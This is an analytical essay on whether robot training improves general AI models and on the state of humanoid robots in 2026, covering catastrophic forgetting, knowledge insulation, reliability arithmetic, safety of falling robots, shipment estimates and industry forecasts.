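The smallest model lost 87% of its score for generating answers, and the largest lost about 4%. Researchers call this kind of loss catastrophic forgetting. It happens because training changes the weights to fit the new data, which can weaken old abilities that the new data doesn't require.

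More than 90% of the training mixture had nothing to do with robots, and only 0.5% was ordinary text, from Wikipedia, so training on short captions and answers may have caused most of this loss. For the same reason, the largest model's tiny gain in understanding can't be attributed to the robot data. Training a version on the same mixture without the robot data would have separated its effect from that of the other data, but Driess, Xia and colleagues did not do this.

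PaLM-E's results on questions about pictures are also inconclusive. On OK-VQA, whose questions require outside knowledge, the largest version scored 66.1, and PaLI, a model with no robot training, scored 64.5. On another set of picture questions, PaLI scored 84.3 and PaLM-E scored 80.0. PaLI had extra training for each test and PaLM-E was much larger, so neither gap measures the effect of robot data.

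Freezing the language model and training only the parts that feed images into it prevents the loss completely, but a frozen language model can't learn anything from the robots either. To find out whether robot experience improves general ability, developers have to let the language model's weights change and risk some forgetting.

### How learning to move damages a model

Many vision-language-action models face an additional problem because they attach a new action module, which starts with random weights, to a trained vision-language model (the backbone). Training calculates the error in the predicted movement, then works backwards through the network to find how each weight contributed. The resulting adjustments, called the gradient, pass through the action module before they reach the backbone.

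A model with two weights shows why this is harmful. The backbone multiplies its input $x$ by $w$, and the action module multiplies the result by $v$ to get a movement. If the correct movement is $a^*$, the squared error is $(vwx - a^*)^2$, and training changes $w$ in proportion to

$$-2\,(vwx - a^*)\,v\,x$$

Let $x$, $w$ and $a^*$ all be 1. If $v$ starts at 0.5, the expression is 0.5 and training raises $w$. If $v$ starts at −0.5, the expression is −1.5 and training lowers $w$. The same recording therefore changes the backbone in opposite directions depending on the random starting value of $v$. The action module soon improves, but by then the backbone may have lost some of what it had learned.

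*Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports signs of this in Physical Intelligence's model π0. When told to put a spoon in a bin, the robot grasped a piece of rubbish instead. Freezing the backbone's weights did not solve the problem. The backbone had never trained on robot data, so performance fell to 0%.

Their remedy, knowledge insulation, has three parts. The backbone learns to predict movements as tokens, as RT-2 did. It also continues to train on captions, questions about pictures and other general data. Meanwhile, the action module learns to produce smooth movements from the backbone's activations, but a stop-gradient, the device that V-JEPA 2 uses against collapse, blocks its adjustments from reaching the backbone. In outline, training drives down

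$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tokens}}(\text{backbone}) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{movements}}\big(\text{action module},\, \text{sg}(\text{backbone})\big)$$

While operating, the robot uses only the fast action module, because predicting one second of movement token by token would take about 750 milliseconds.

The original π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps to clear a table about as well. Insulation adds about 20% to the computation, but the reduction in steps far outweighs this. Robots also followed instructions better with the stop-gradient on, which supports the explanation about gradients. The general data helped most with unfamiliar objects. On DROID, a shared test with real robots, the new method scored 0.55 and π0 scored 0.49, each plus or minus 0.09, so the advantage there is less certain.

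The company was testing its own method, and it measured success mainly by what robots did. Following an instruction about a spoon is indirect evidence that a model still understands language, and weak evidence of its grasp of history or mathematics. Insulation is also meant to preserve what the model already knew, so even if it worked perfectly, it wouldn't show that robot training improves general intelligence.

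### Do better vision-language models make better policies?

If seeing, reasoning and moving all depended on one general ability, the vision-language models that do best on ordinary tests should also make the best robot policies. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM4VLA*, tested this by turning nine such models into policies in the same way. They added a small action module with less than 1% of the model's parameters and trained each model on the same robot recordings. These are some of the results in three simulated benchmarks:

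| Vision-language model | Calvin (tasks finished out of 5) | SimplerEnv | LIBERO's long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3VL-2B | 4.14 | 49.0% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3VL-8B | 4.04 | 58.3% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3VL-30B | 4.08 | 44.8% | 46.8% |
| PaliGemma-1 | 3.51 | 55.3% | 44.2% |
| Kosmos-2 | 3.10 | 60.4% | 55.0% |

On Calvin, the models that were better at answering questions about pictures also made better policies. The other two benchmarks showed no clear relation. Kosmos-2, the smallest model, came last on Calvin but first on SimplerEnv, where a Qwen model with about 18 times as many parameters came last.

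Some of this disorder is probably noise. Each model had 96 attempts on SimplerEnv, and Kosmos-2 and Qwen3VL-8B differed by only two successes. The researchers also reported each model's best result from several saved versions and settings, which favours lucky runs. But chance is unlikely to explain why a large, modern model did no better than a small one on two of the three benchmarks.

They also taught the models about robots in words before training them to control robots. One set of training data covered sizes, distances and positions in rooms, and raised a Qwen model's score on VSI-Bench, the test about videos of rooms, by about 15%. Another used questions about 176,000 real robot trajectories and improved results on its own test by 60%. Yet the policies built on these models did slightly worse on Calvin than one built on the original model. The drop was smallest for the version trained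 on both embodied and general questions.

The 15% gain shows that training a model on spatial questions helps it answer spatial questions. Embodied data did raise the score on a test without a robot, but the training and the test were both about the layout of rooms, and the data came from depth cameras rather than from robots that acted.

Changing the image encoder did improve control. Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3VL-4B to predict the movements in real robot recordings, then froze its image encoder and built a policy on the model. The policy succeeded 27.6% of the time without the training on recordings, 28.0% when that training had changed only the language part, and 45.7% when it had also changed the image encoder. The researchers conclude that a model needs different visual features to act in a scene than to describe it.

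This result needs caution because both stages used the same collection of recordings, and the gain shrank to 3.1 points when the encoder could also learn during the second stage. It still casts some doubt on the idea that robot experience improves general vision. If robot control and general vision need different features, training for one could make the model worse at the other, particularly if the model is small. The experiment measured only control, so it doesn't show whether the altered encoder became better or worse at ordinary pictures.

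### Gemini Robotics-ER

Google's Gemini Robotics-ER models are the best candidates for general models that robotics has improved. "ER" stands for embodied reasoning, which includes pointing to objects, judging distances and recognising when a task is finished. The models plan and give instructions, and a separate policy usually moves the robot.

*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) reports that ER 1.5 had a higher combined score than other leading models on 15 tests of embodied reasoning. Its combined score on general questions about images, graduate-level science and programming was "comparable" to those of other models in its class. So a developer can specialise a model for robots without the obvious loss of general ability seen in the smaller versions of PaLM-E. But Google did not claim a general gain, and ER 1.5 differs from its competitors in more than robot data.

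ER 1.5 was certainly a better planner for robots, as expected of a model trained for the job. On eight long tasks, such as packing a suitcase or sorting rubbish by rules it had to look up, bad plans or instructions caused failures in 9% of cases, compared with 25.5% for the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Counting is useful well beyond robotics. ER 1.5 can count the objects in a picture by pointing to each one, and Google DeepMind (2026) reports that the next version, ER 1.6, counts and points better than the general-purpose Gemini 3.0 Flash. But a model can learn to point from pictures that people have marked, so the improvement doesn't necessarily come from having a body.

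Google often credits general progress in its models for their gains in robot-related skills. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) introduced a test of embodied reasoning called ERQA and found that ordinary Gemini 2.0 models scored highest in their classes. With step-by-step reasoning, a general technique, the smaller of two models outscored the larger one answering directly. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (July 2026) credited Gemini's advances in multimodal understanding for the newest model's better answers to spatial questions. Their results cover robot-related skills and safety, so they can't show whether the model also improved at chemistry or code.

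### General models help robots more clearly than robots help general models

The evidence that general training helps robots is much stronger than the evidence that robot training helps elsewhere. In experiments by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, policies that started without a trained vision-language model performed far worse on Calvin and SimplerEnv. General data helped π0's successors handle unfamiliar objects. In a test by Yao and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra outscored π0.5, which reached 41.4% after training on the benchmark's demonstrations.

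General models can now also produce robot data. In *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution*, Kim, Trevithick and colleagues (2026) had Astra control a real robot and kept its successful attempts as demonstrations. A fast policy trained on 20 human and 20 Astra demonstrations per task succeeded in 41 of 80 attempts, as many as one trained on 40 human demonstrations. When Astra gave the policy instructions as it worked, successes rose to 52. Astra could not yet replace human demonstrators, because it started with five human demonstrations of each task and closed a lid in only two of ten trials. Short examples of how to correct a mistake raised its successes at closing the lid to five.

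Studies of transfer from robot training to other skills have found a few gains on closely related visual skills and some signs that larger models avoid losses. None of these studies measures $\Delta$, so we don't know whether the effect is zero. Robotics researchers mostly want working robots, so they have little reason to test a policy on unrelated skills such as algebra. Robot data has also been scarce, and adding a small amount of it to an enormous amount of text might have an effect too small to notice.

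In the nearest large comparison, which used video, Tong and colleagues doubled a model's training data by adding visual material, and its language performance hardly changed. I think this makes a large benefit from robot recordings less likely, although ordinary video doesn't include the actions that are supposed to make robot data special.

### A test that could settle it

A company with a large collection of robot recordings could measure $\Delta$ fairly directly. It would train several copies of one multimodal model on a trillion tokens each. Nine tenths of the data would be identical, and the remaining 100 billion tokens would differ:

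| Version | The 100 billion tokens that differ |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | More text, pictures and video like the rest |
| Robot | Camera images, joint positions, movements and their results |
| Watching only | Robot video without the movements or joint positions |
| Mismatched | Robot recordings with the movements swapped between them |
| Computer | Games and programs in which an agent acts and sees the result |

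Comparing the robot version with the ordinary one gives $\Delta$. The watching-only version shows whether video alone would have been enough. The mismatched version has data in the same format as the robot version, but its actions have no true link to their results. If the robot version does no better than the mismatched one, it has learned nothing from the link between actions and results.

The amount of robot data is realistic. With three cameras, five pictures per second from each and 144 tokens per picture, an hour of recording takes

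$$3 \times 5 \times 144 \times 3{,}600 \approx 7.8 \text{ million tokens}$$

At that rate, 100 billion tokens is about 13,000 hours of recordings, not much more than π0 trained on in 2024. The recordings would need to cover many places and tasks, because thousands of hours of the same few chores would be a weak test.

The company would test every version on language, mathematics, science and code, on written and visual questions about unfamiliar physical situations, and on new games. It should also have each version control an unfamiliar robot, to confirm that models learned from the robot data. The tests need to be large, because chance alone can produce a four-point gap between two models that each answer about 70% of 1,000 questions correctly. Training each version more than once would help separate real effects from luck.

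The effect of this training also depends on model size. It severely damaged PaLM-E's language ability at 12 billion parameters but did little harm at 562 billion. The company should therefore repeat the comparison at three or more sizes and check whether $\Delta$ rises or falls as models grow.

If the robot version beat all the others at mathematics or code, and its lead grew as the models got larger, that would be strong evidence that robots are a route to general intelligence. If it did better only on questions about objects and space, that would support the narrower claim that robot data supplies information about the physical world that other training data lacks. If the computer version did equally well, the benefit would come from learning by acting rather than from having a body, and developers could get it from games and programs at a fraction of the cost.

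## Humanoid robots: hands, reliability and use

The recordings for such an experiment would have to come from robots that handle many kinds of objects, and makers of humanoids promise machines that can do any manual job a person can. In September 2025, Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the vacuum-cleaner company iRobot after his work on can-collecting robots, called that promise "pure fantasy thinking", at least for the next few decades.

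### Brooks's argument about touch

The argument in Brooks's *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* runs as follows:

1. Humanoids make economic sense only if they can take over existing manual jobs, so they must handle objects about as well as people do.
2. Companies hope to teach them as others taught computers to recognise speech, label pictures and write, by training a network on a great deal of data.
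3. In those three fields, engineers already had good ways to capture the data and prepare it for the network.
4. Nobody has an equivalent for touch, and human dexterity depends on touch.
5. So a robot that learns from videos of people's hands will not become dexterous.

Speech is the clearest example of the third step. Telephone engineers had worked out which parts of a voice people need to hear to understand it, and speech systems borrowed their methods. Before any learning starts, these systems typically cut the sound into overlapping frames of about 25 milliseconds and split each frame into frequency bands. Cameras capture what people need to recognise a scene, and writing had already turned language into symbols. But people have never developed a way to record a touch, send it to someone else and play it back.

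Brooks also counts the design of the networks as built-in knowledge. Early image classifiers were designed to detect the same pattern anywhere in a picture, based on research into cat and monkey brains. This part of his argument is weaker because many newer encoders learn more of a picture's structure from data. They still require a picture as input, so his point about recording holds.

His fourth step relies on physiology. The hairless skin of a hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. Some detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip, and others detect the skin stretching. Muscles and tendons also sense force. Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden filmed a woman taking a match from a box and lighting it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long.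 Video of her hand would not show how hard she gripped the match.

The woman did eventually light the match, but she had learned to do it with feeling in her fingers. One of Brooks's readers suggested that a machine might learn the same tasks from other sensors. Brooks replied that he did not dispute this and objected only to learning from ordinary video alone, which Tesla and Figure, another humanoid maker, had said they would do, so his conclusion is narrower than his title. He also has a commercial interest in the question, because his present company makes wheeled warehouse robots and has had to explain to investors why it doesn't build humanoids.

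### Grippers, hands and force data in 2026

Another reader pointed out that sceptics once said the same about language, and that language models became proficient anyway. The comparison is a fair warning against confident forecasts. But text contains the next word a language model has to predict, whereas video gives at most indirect signs of the force a hand has to apply.

Some developers have started to record force directly. ACE Robotics uses wearable sensors to record the grip and movements of workers in shops and hotels, according to Reuters interviews that Arab News republished in late 2026. Brooks praised a device from a group at MIT, a glove with a robot hand fixed to it. The wearer's fingers move the robot's fingers and feel resistance at the joints, while touch sensors in the robot hand record the contact. Such data could prove Brooks's forecast wrong without refuting his argument,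 since he asked for data of this kind.

Robots can also do skilled work without humanlike hands. GPT-6 Astra folded towels and turned dice with simple grippers. The battery maker CATL told Reuters that robots from the start-up Spirit AI connect flexible wires at one of its plants, and that more than 99% of insertions succeed. Brooks accepts that a robot hand can perform one task well in a video, but he doubts that the skill extends to other tasks. The CATL result does not test this because it covers only wire fitting.

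The best robot hands now match or surpass the dexterity of a human hand, according to the Hindustan Times. Ludovic Righetti, a roboticist at New York University, says in the same article that they cannot match its sensitivity. A person can easily find a single grain of sand by touch. The two claims are compatible if "dexterity" means how well the fingers move. Brooks uses the word to mean what someone can do with a hand, such as picking the right object out of a bag without looking, which requires a sense of touch.

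### Why a bigger robot is more dangerous

Brooks also objects that today's humanoids are dangerous to people nearby when they walk. They stay upright by using powerful motors to correct each wobble, and if one falls anyway, its metal legs can swing hard enough to injure someone. He advises people to keep three metres away from a full-size humanoid while it walks.

Humanoid robots that seem safe when small become much more dangerous as they get taller, because the energy in their moving limbs grows faster than their height. Multiplying every length by $s$ multiplies the mass by $s^3$. Limbs moving at the same speed then have $s^3$ times the kinetic energy, which gives Brooks's figures of 3.375 times for a robot 50% bigger and 8 times for one twice the size.

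A taller robot also has further to fall. The energy released is

$$E = mgh$$

where $m$ is the mass, $g$ is 9.8 m/s² and $h$ is the distance that the centre of mass drops. Since $m$ grows by $s^3$ and $h$ by $s$, the energy grows by $s^4$. Suppose a robot is 1.2 m tall, weighs 30 kg and drops 0.6 m. It releases about 176 joules. The same design at 1.8 m would weigh about 101 kg, drop 0.9 m and release about 890 joules, five times as much. Lighter materials help, but a 70 kg robot of that height would still release about 617.

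A reader who seemed to speak for Agility Robotics, the maker of the humanoid Digit, replied that factories already keep robots and workers apart. The reader expected a humanoid that could safely leave its enclosure within 24 months, by autumn 2027, and called that forecast "conservative". Until then, a factory has to set aside a separate area for the robot, which loses part of the advantage of fitting into human spaces. Wheels make a fall much less likely but rule out most stairs.

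### Backflips and the blind gymnast

Robots competed in the high jump and table tennis at the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing. Developers usually train such movements in simulation, where a robot can fall thousands of times without breaking. A computer that simulates 4,000 robots at normal speed produces about 11 years of practice in one day.

A backflip is well suited to training in simulation because its success depends mainly on a flat floor and on the robot's own weight, joints and motors, which the maker knows precisely. Folding a shirt depends on how cloth bends and slides, which is much harder to simulate. Jerry Wang of Manycore Tech, a company that designs simulated environments, told Reuters that simulations cannot perfectly reproduce physical interactions. Roboticists call the difference between simulation and reality the simulation gap.

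Jim Fan, Nvidia's director of robotics, calls one consequence the "blind gymnast" problem. The robot performs an impressive routine without seeing its surroundings, so the routine fails if an unexpected obstacle, such as a kerb or a small child, gets in the way.

Developers can reduce the problem by changing the simulation from one attempt to the next. They choose the conditions $\xi$, such as the friction of the floor and the position of obstacles, at random from a range $p$, and look for the policy $\pi$ with the best average score $R$:

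$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p}\big[R(\pi, \xi)\big]$$

A policy trained on kerbs in many places may learn to step over them, but if the training distribution $p$ never includes ice, its training does not prepare it for ice.

A backflip is therefore good evidence that a robot has strong motors and that its body was simulated accurately, but not that it can cope with anything new. General-purpose models tend to be better at handling new situations and worse at controlling a body. In Anthropic's tests, none could get a simulated humanoid up off the floor.

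### What 99% reliability means over a working day

A robot that can do a job once may still be useless to an employer. If each of $n$ steps succeeds with probability $p$, the steps are independent and the robot cannot recover from a mistake, the whole task succeeds with probability $p^n$. Take a 20-step task that lasts five minutes, which a robot attempts 96 times in an eight-hour day:

| Success per step | Success at whole task | Failed tasks per day | Chance of a day with no failures |
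|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 84 | practically none |
| 99% | 82% | 17.5 | 1 in 240 million |
| 99.9% | 98% | 1.9 | 15% |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 0.2 | 83% |

A robot that succeeds at 99% of steps fails about once every 27 minutes. If a worker needs three minutes to fix each failure, one robot takes up nearly an hour of the worker's day, so one person could look after nine robots at most. At a 90% success rate, each robot would need more than four hours of help a day.

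Robots that notice their mistakes do better. In tests by Du and colleagues, Astra eventually corrected 57.7% of its failures. A robot that corrected the same share of failures at every step would complete 42% of 20-step tasks instead of 12% if its steps succeeded 90% of the time, and 92% instead of 82% if they succeeded 99% of the time. These figures assume that failures are independent, but real failures come in clusters, because a robot that misjudges one shiny box will probably misjudge the next.

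Laboratory tests are far too short to measure 99.9% reliability. Twenty successes in a row would look perfect in most studies, but a robot with a true success rate of 86% would achieve this in about one in twenty such tests. To show a success rate of at least 99.9% with 95% confidence, a robot would need about 3,000 successes in a row.

The hardware also has to last. Reflex, a company in Brooklyn, wants the wires in its robots to survive at least 20 million bends. A wire that bends once every two seconds for eight hours a day would reach that number in about 1,400 days.

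### How many humanoids, at what price

Estimates of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 differ by a factor of two. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 worldwide. Smart Analytics Global, another research firm, counted about 19,100 (TechRepublic, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*, 2026). Chinese industry bodies give higher figures for China alone. One claimed over 30,000 (ChinaTechNews, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China*, 2026), and another over 40,000 (Tao and Zhang, *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, 2026).

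Part of the disagreement over shipment numbers is about what counts as a humanoid. The two largest makers are AgiBot and Unitree, both Chinese, and Unitree objects to counting AgiBot's wheeled models, according to Xataka's *Los envíos de robots humanoides se han triplicado* (2026). But wheeled models cannot explain the whole disagreement, because the research firms also differ on Unitree, which concentrates on two-legged robots. Smart Analytics Global puts Unitree's shipments at about 5,900, and Counterpoint puts them at more than 7,000. Both firms say total humanoid shipments nearly quadrupled in a year.

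The average price of a Unitree humanoid fell 72%, from 593,400 yuan (about $82,600) in 2023 to 166,400 yuan in 2025. Liu and He (2026), in *China's humanoid robots have captivated the world*, give a price range from about $19,000 for entry models to over $100,000 for advanced ones.

Many customers rent humanoid robots. The Dong-Ilbo's *China’s humanoid robot rentals shift from novelty to service* (2026) describes an AgiBot X2 that rented for 3,599 yuan a day. It could chat, wave and perform four preset dances of about a minute each, and the customer steered it with a joystick or a phone. An engineer usually accompanies each rented robot, according to People's Daily's *Short-term rental boom puts humanoid robots to work on short gigs*. Ai Lin, who runs a rental business in Hangzhou, told Liu and He that today's humanoids cannot operate on their own and are "basically oversized toys".

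### Who buys them

Counterpoint says more than 60% of humanoid shipments were for entertainment, data collection or research, while Smart Analytics Global says more than 70% were for industrial and commercial use, up from about 50% a year earlier. The two estimates seem to describe different markets, so people can cite a research firm to argue either that humanoids have found real work or that they haven't.

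Xataka gives Counterpoint's shares in detail. The number of robots in each row below is that share of 22,000:

| Use | Share | Robots (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment and performance | 33.6% | 7,400 |
| Data production and research | 27.0% | 5,900 |
| Service and guidance | 19.0% | 4,200 |
| Manufacturing | 12.8% | 2,800 |
| Warehousing and logistics | 4.9% | 1,100 |

The likeliest explanation is the word "commercial". A shopping centre that hires a dancing robot is a commercial customer. If "industrial and commercial" covers everything in the table except data production and research, Counterpoint's own figures give

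$$33.6 + 19.0 + 12.8 + 4.9 = 70.3\%$$

which agrees with Smart Analytics Global. Other analysts have used the word in this way. In the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AgiBot gains lead in world humanoid robot uptrend* (2026), a summary of figures from the research firm Omdia lists performances and entertainment under "commercial deployment".

The match may still be a coincidence. The 70% figure comes from the firm's founder, Linda Sui, quoted by WAM in *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026), and neither WAM nor TechRepublic gives her definition. TechRepublic groups performance with research and education when it describes Unitree's customers, which suggests that Sui's firm may not count shows as commercial. If so, the two firms disagree, because Counterpoint's total for service, manufacturing and logistics is only 36.7% without entertainment.

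Sui's firm, Smart Analytics Global, was cautious about humanoids a few months earlier. In April, its *Humanoid and Quadruped Robot Shipments to Grow 73% CAGR Through 2030* attributed growth largely to supply, called large-scale deployment of humanoids "early" and said that four-legged robots led in real use. Humanoids may have moved into factories suddenly since then, but Counterpoint's detailed breakdown is better evidence than a single undefined total. By that breakdown, fewer than 4,000 humanoids went to factories and warehouses in six months.

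### What humanoids do at work

A humanoid robot delivered to a factory may not be doing useful work there. Marco Wang of the research firm Interact Analysis estimates that makers produced over 20,000 humanoids in 2025 and that only about 10% went into real-world applications, mostly small trials. IDC (2026) found that more than 85% of deployments were in performances, education, data collection and guided tours.

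Most accounts of humanoids and similar robots at work in 2026 come from the companies that sell them. Ant Group's robotics company, Robbyant, says its robots handle orders in two Shanghai pharmacies, where staff check the medicines. In Global Times' *From hotels to homes, China's service robots move beyond showrooms* (2026), X Square says its robot has received several hundred bookings for housework, which it does alongside human cleaners. In the same article, KEENON Robotics says it has eight robots at a Shanghai hotel, where a humanoid greets guests and hands out gifts while non-humanoid robots make deliveries and clean.

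The evidence for CATL's wire-fitting robots is better because CATL, the customer, reported the result. But CATL also chose the task and measured the success itself, so the result isn't independently confirmed. It also covers only one operation. At a 99% success rate, a robot making 500 insertions a day would leave five for someone to fix.

None of these accounts includes how long a robot works before a person has to step in. An independent measurement of this over several months would be more useful than another count of shipments.

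### Forecasts

Elon Musk said in January 2026 that Tesla would start selling its Optimus humanoid to the public by the end of 2027 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *An MIT roboticist who cofounded bankrupt robot vacuum maker iRobot*). Alex Gajewski, co-founder of the robotics company Pantograph, expects that in less than two years a robot will be able to assemble copies of itself. Both men have a commercial interest in robots, and Liu and He note that Optimus has already been delayed repeatedly.

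Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, said in late 2026 that his company had tested GPT-6 on robots with encouraging results, according to Arab News. He said GPT-7 could bring robotics its "ChatGPT moment" if OpenAI releases it in 2027. He defines that moment as a robot completing 80% of tasks in 80% of unfamiliar environments from spoken instructions. That would be a major advance in generalisation, but the robot could still fail one task in five even in the environments where it met that standard. The consultant Georg Stieler similarly told Reuters that the optimists may be right about demonstrations, but that he would add "years, not months" before customers can rely on the robots.

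Research firms expect humanoid robot shipments to grow. Counterpoint forecasts more than 50,000 in 2026, and Smart Analytics Global forecasts nearly 60,000. Smart Analytics Global expects 500,000 in 2030, but no mass market for general household humanoids within five years.

Brooks expects the first profitable deployment of a humanoid with even minimal dexterity to take more than ten years. He will be wrong if a customer such as CATL shows before 2035 that such a humanoid earns back its cost. He also thinks that in fifteen years there will be plenty of robots called humanoids, but with wheels, grippers and perhaps three arms. This forecast is harder to disprove, because if such machines succeed, both Brooks and the companies he criticises could claim to have been right.

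### Does the human shape add to intelligence?

Supporters of the human shape say it fits human spaces and lets robots learn from recordings of people. In *Do robots dream of human forms, or just practical tasks?* (Chen, 2026), Hu Zheqi of the humanoid maker Yue Quan Bionics adds that one humanoid could replace separate machines for cleaning, cooking and laundry. Mo Yilin of Tsinghua University, who is also chief scientist of a robotics company, told Chen that developers copy people because nobody yet knows what a general-purpose robot should look like. He expects designs to diverge once their uses are clear.

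Most of these points concern usefulness. Only the one about recordings concerns intelligence, and developers have found other ways to get the same benefit. Generalist AI uses handheld grippers. Robbyant trained its software on 20 robot configurations from 17 brands. Astra learned to correct its movements on ordinary arms with two-fingered grippers, in experiments that didn't require a head or legs.

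Hands are the part of the humanoid body most likely to help a robot learn. If developers collect large amounts of data on how people grip things, a robot hand with five touch-sensitive fingers could use it most directly, and might learn about weight, texture and friction in ways that a camera and a gripper could not. But that hand could be mounted on a wheeled base or a bench. Legs seem to add the least, since developers can train balance separately in simulation.

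The human shape could also help indirectly, by selling more robots. AgiBot expects to gather more data as it sells more machines. Ten thousand robots working around the clock would record

$$10{,}000 \times 24 \times 365 = 87.6 \text{ million hours}$$

a year, and in ten years would reach the 876 million hours in Goldberg's data gap. A fleet of wheeled arms could do the same, however, and variety matters more than hours. A humanoid that repeats four dances in shopping centres adds very little to what a model can learn, even if its shape is the reason somebody hired it.
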